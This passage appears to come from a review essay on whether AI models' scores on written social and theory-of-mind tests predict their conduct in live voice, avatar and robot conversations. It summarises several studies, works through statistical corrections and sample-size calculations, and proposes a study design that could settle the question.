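*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) describes MOSAIC, in which models have to act. Two players share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. Only one player knows which box it is, and that player has to help or mislead the other. Both can move, turn and change their facial expression, and they speak in three of the ten rounds. At the end, the box nearer to the uninformed player opens.

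The vision-language models tested were small open ones, with up to 14 billion parameters, and none managed both halves of the task. Most did not give clear signals. When InternVL3.5-14B was helping, it moved and looked towards the right box fairly consistently, but the other player's final position was almost unrelated to these signals. A program with a purpose-built component for tracking beliefs did much better, so the task is possible.

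The experiment can't establish that the models had the right beliefs but failed to act on them, although the title suggests this. Yan and colleagues did not give the same models a separate written theory-of-mind test, so a model that failed may also have misjudged the other player's beliefs. No people played the game. Replacing the picture with a blank one made little difference to the outcomes of the two models tested this way, perhaps because the text they received already described where everything was.

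There is a little evidence that skill at one social task only weakly predicts skill at another, even within a single test. In SocialOmni, a test by Xie and colleagues, eleven systems' scores for identifying who is speaking correlate at only about .20 with their scores for judging when to speak, although several of the systems received no sound.

### From simulated partners to people

The closest test of predictive validity is *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026). They took GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and applied techniques that raise scores on written theory-of-mind tests. Two were prompts, one of which tells the model to take the other person's perspective, and the others were forms of extra training. The researchers then checked whether the improved versions also did better in conversation.

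In simulated conversations where a user needed help with problems such as maths or physics, none of the techniques produced a significant overall improvement, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.3. In simulated emotional support, the prompts raised GPT-4o's score from about 7.4 to 7.6. The training made Llama's replies worse on ethics.

Then 100 people chatted with the models about a problem such as academic pressure. In each of three rounds, they ranked replies from the different versions without knowing which was which. With GPT-4o, the best technique had an average rank of 2.43 and the unmodified model 2.53, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The differences were not statistically significant for either model.

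A higher written score did not noticeably improve people's experience. But this is weaker evidence against written tests than it looks, because coaching can raise a score without improving the underlying ability. Coaching students on an entrance exam's questions may not make them better at their degree, even if uncoached students' scores predict degree results well. The ranking procedure also made a null result more likely, because the conversation always continued from the top-ranked reply. Nobody had a whole conversation with one version, so small advantages could not build up. Everyone typed, so the study provides no evidence about voices or faces.

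Another approach is to test one language model through different interfaces. The model's text score is then the same for every version, so it can't predict any difference between them. Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, had 32 people use GPT-3.5 as a typed chatbot, as a voice from behind a screen, and as Pepper, a humanoid robot. People ran into the most failures, including interruptions, transcription errors and nonsensical answers, with the voice and the fewest with text. They were also more satisfied with text than with the voice, but did not rate any version as significantly more likeable or intelligent.

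Part of the trouble was timing. Pepper lowered its arms and tilted its head when it had finished speaking, but people who only heard the voice often couldn't tell when to talk. Newer systems that take in speech directly avoid some of these errors.

Giving a system a body does not reliably help. In *Botson* (2026), people rated GPT-4o as more helpful when it was only a voice (4.33) than when it spoke through a small robot (2.83), partly because the robot's voice sounded less natural. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), participants rated a voice as slightly more effective than a virtual human (8.15 against 7.2 out of 10), but this compares averages without a significance test.

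These studies show that the same model can do well or badly depending on how it is delivered, but they don't show that written scores are poor predictors. If every model lost one point when put into a robot, the written test could still predict perfectly which robot would be best. The ranking would change only if some models lost more than others, and each of these studies used just one or two models.

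### Words and nonverbal behaviour in live systems

Experiments that vary a system's words or nonverbal behaviour give some support to the argument that words matter most. Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, had 20 people talk to a virtual-reality counsellor that, depending on the session, acknowledged their feelings in words, copied their expressions and posture, did both or did neither. The wording had the most reliable effect on how empathic people found the counsellor. In *TANDE* (2026), an avatar nodded, murmured responses or stayed still while the same language model supplied the conversation, and rapport, perceived empathy and engagement did not differ significantly.

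However, the nonverbal behaviour may not have been very good. The counsellor could copy only smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching, and it did so two to four seconds late. A person who did that might seem odd rather than empathic. In *A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025), 65 people talked to a robot. Those whose robot combined active listening with short responses matched to their mood disclosed the most and felt most listened to. Active listening can involve what a robot says as well as when it responds, so this result doesn't separate words from timing either.

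All three experiments measure how a system comes across, which is only part of social skill. The virtual counsellor received only a transcript of what people said, so it could seem empathic without detecting anything in their voices.

There is better evidence that a speech system can choose its words well and still not sound human. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine speech systems and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the systems to be human in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. Raters scored the systems close to people on logic and memory but well below them on intonation and emotional expression.

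A system could fail this test because it sounds like a machine and still understand the person it is talking to. But the voice wasn't the only problem. When the researchers had speech software read out scripts, many of them from real conversations, listeners judged the recordings to be human more often than they judged most of the systems to be. The researchers had evened out the pauses, so timing could not explain much of the difference.

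On this evidence, a system's score on a written test probably gives some indication of how well it will do on tasks it can complete by talking, and less of how well it will do on tasks that depend on noticing how someone looks or sounds. Systems do fail separately at noticing these cues, but it isn't known whether those failures change how the systems rank.

### The missing correlation

Two searches of research preprints found no study that measured the same models on a written social test and in live voice or face-to-face conversation. Such a study may exist elsewhere, and the searches did not cover work on whether simulated users behave like real ones.

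Existing correlations don't show whether text scores predict conduct in live interaction. Girard and colleagues' correlation of .52 between transcripts and sound on FriendBench concerns which clips are easy for people, not which models are good. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares model rankings across tasks such as judging politeness and offensiveness, and the correlations range from −.2 to .8. But all the tasks are text, and with only four models, two random rankings would correlate at .8 or higher one time in six.

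A real study would also have a small sample. Suppose researchers tested 11 models and found a correlation of .45 between written and live scores. The model with the higher written score would then also have the higher live score in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The true relationship could be stronger, because unreliable measurements weaken a correlation. Reliability is how consistently a test would order the same models if researchers repeated it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Live scores are likely to be less reliable than written ones, since they depend on who happens to be talking to the model. The standard correction is:

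corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(written reliability × live reliability)

With reliabilities of .8 for the written test and .5 for the live one, this gives:

0.45 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71

The 95% interval on the observed correlation of .45 runs from about −.20 to .83, which is too wide for that result to be encouraging. Correcting both ends in the same way gives −.32 to 1.31, and a correlation can't be greater than 1. The correction adjusts for noise in the scores but can't make up for having too few models. Excluding zero from the interval around .45 would take about 20 independent models, and narrowing the interval to roughly .15 either way would take about 110.

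Models from one family are not independent, because they share training data and methods. Suppose a study uses four models from each of six developers, and scores within a family correlate at .6 on both tests. The 24 models then provide about as much information as 12 unrelated ones:

24 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 11.5

### A study that would settle it

The best design would test every model on the same situations in written, recorded, simulated and live forms. For example, a colleague might agree to cover a shift but sound reluctant because she has other plans. In the written form, the model reads that she hesitated. In the recorded form, it has to hear or see her hesitation. In the other two, it talks with the colleague, who is played by software in the simulated form and by an actor in the live form.

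The actor would know whether the colleague had other plans and would mention them only if asked. The researchers could score whether the model found out and changed its request, without relying only on how much people liked it. Comparing the four forms would show where the correlation falls. If it fell only in the last one, for example, the problem would be dealing with people rather than perception.

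One part of the study would give every model the same equipment, to separate social skill from engineering, and another would have each model use its developer's own speech system. People should also take the test, using the same equipment.

It would be better to take one model from each of 20 developers than several from each of a few. If ten conversations per model give live scores a reliability of .5, the standard formula for lengthening a test says that 40 would give .8:

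(4 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8

That makes 800 conversations, or about 133 hours at ten minutes each. If the true correlation were .71, the observed correlation should be about .57, with a 95% interval from .17 to .81. A study of this size would be enough to show whether a test is useful, but not whether it is good or mediocre.

The models should also take a test that has nothing to do with people, such as mathematics. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so a social test might predict live conduct only because it measures general ability. Suppose the social and mathematics scores each correlate at .6 with live conduct and at .8 with each other. The correlation between the social test and live conduct, with mathematics held constant, is then:

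(0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8) ÷ √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.25

In that case, the clinic could choose its assistant almost as well from the mathematics scores.
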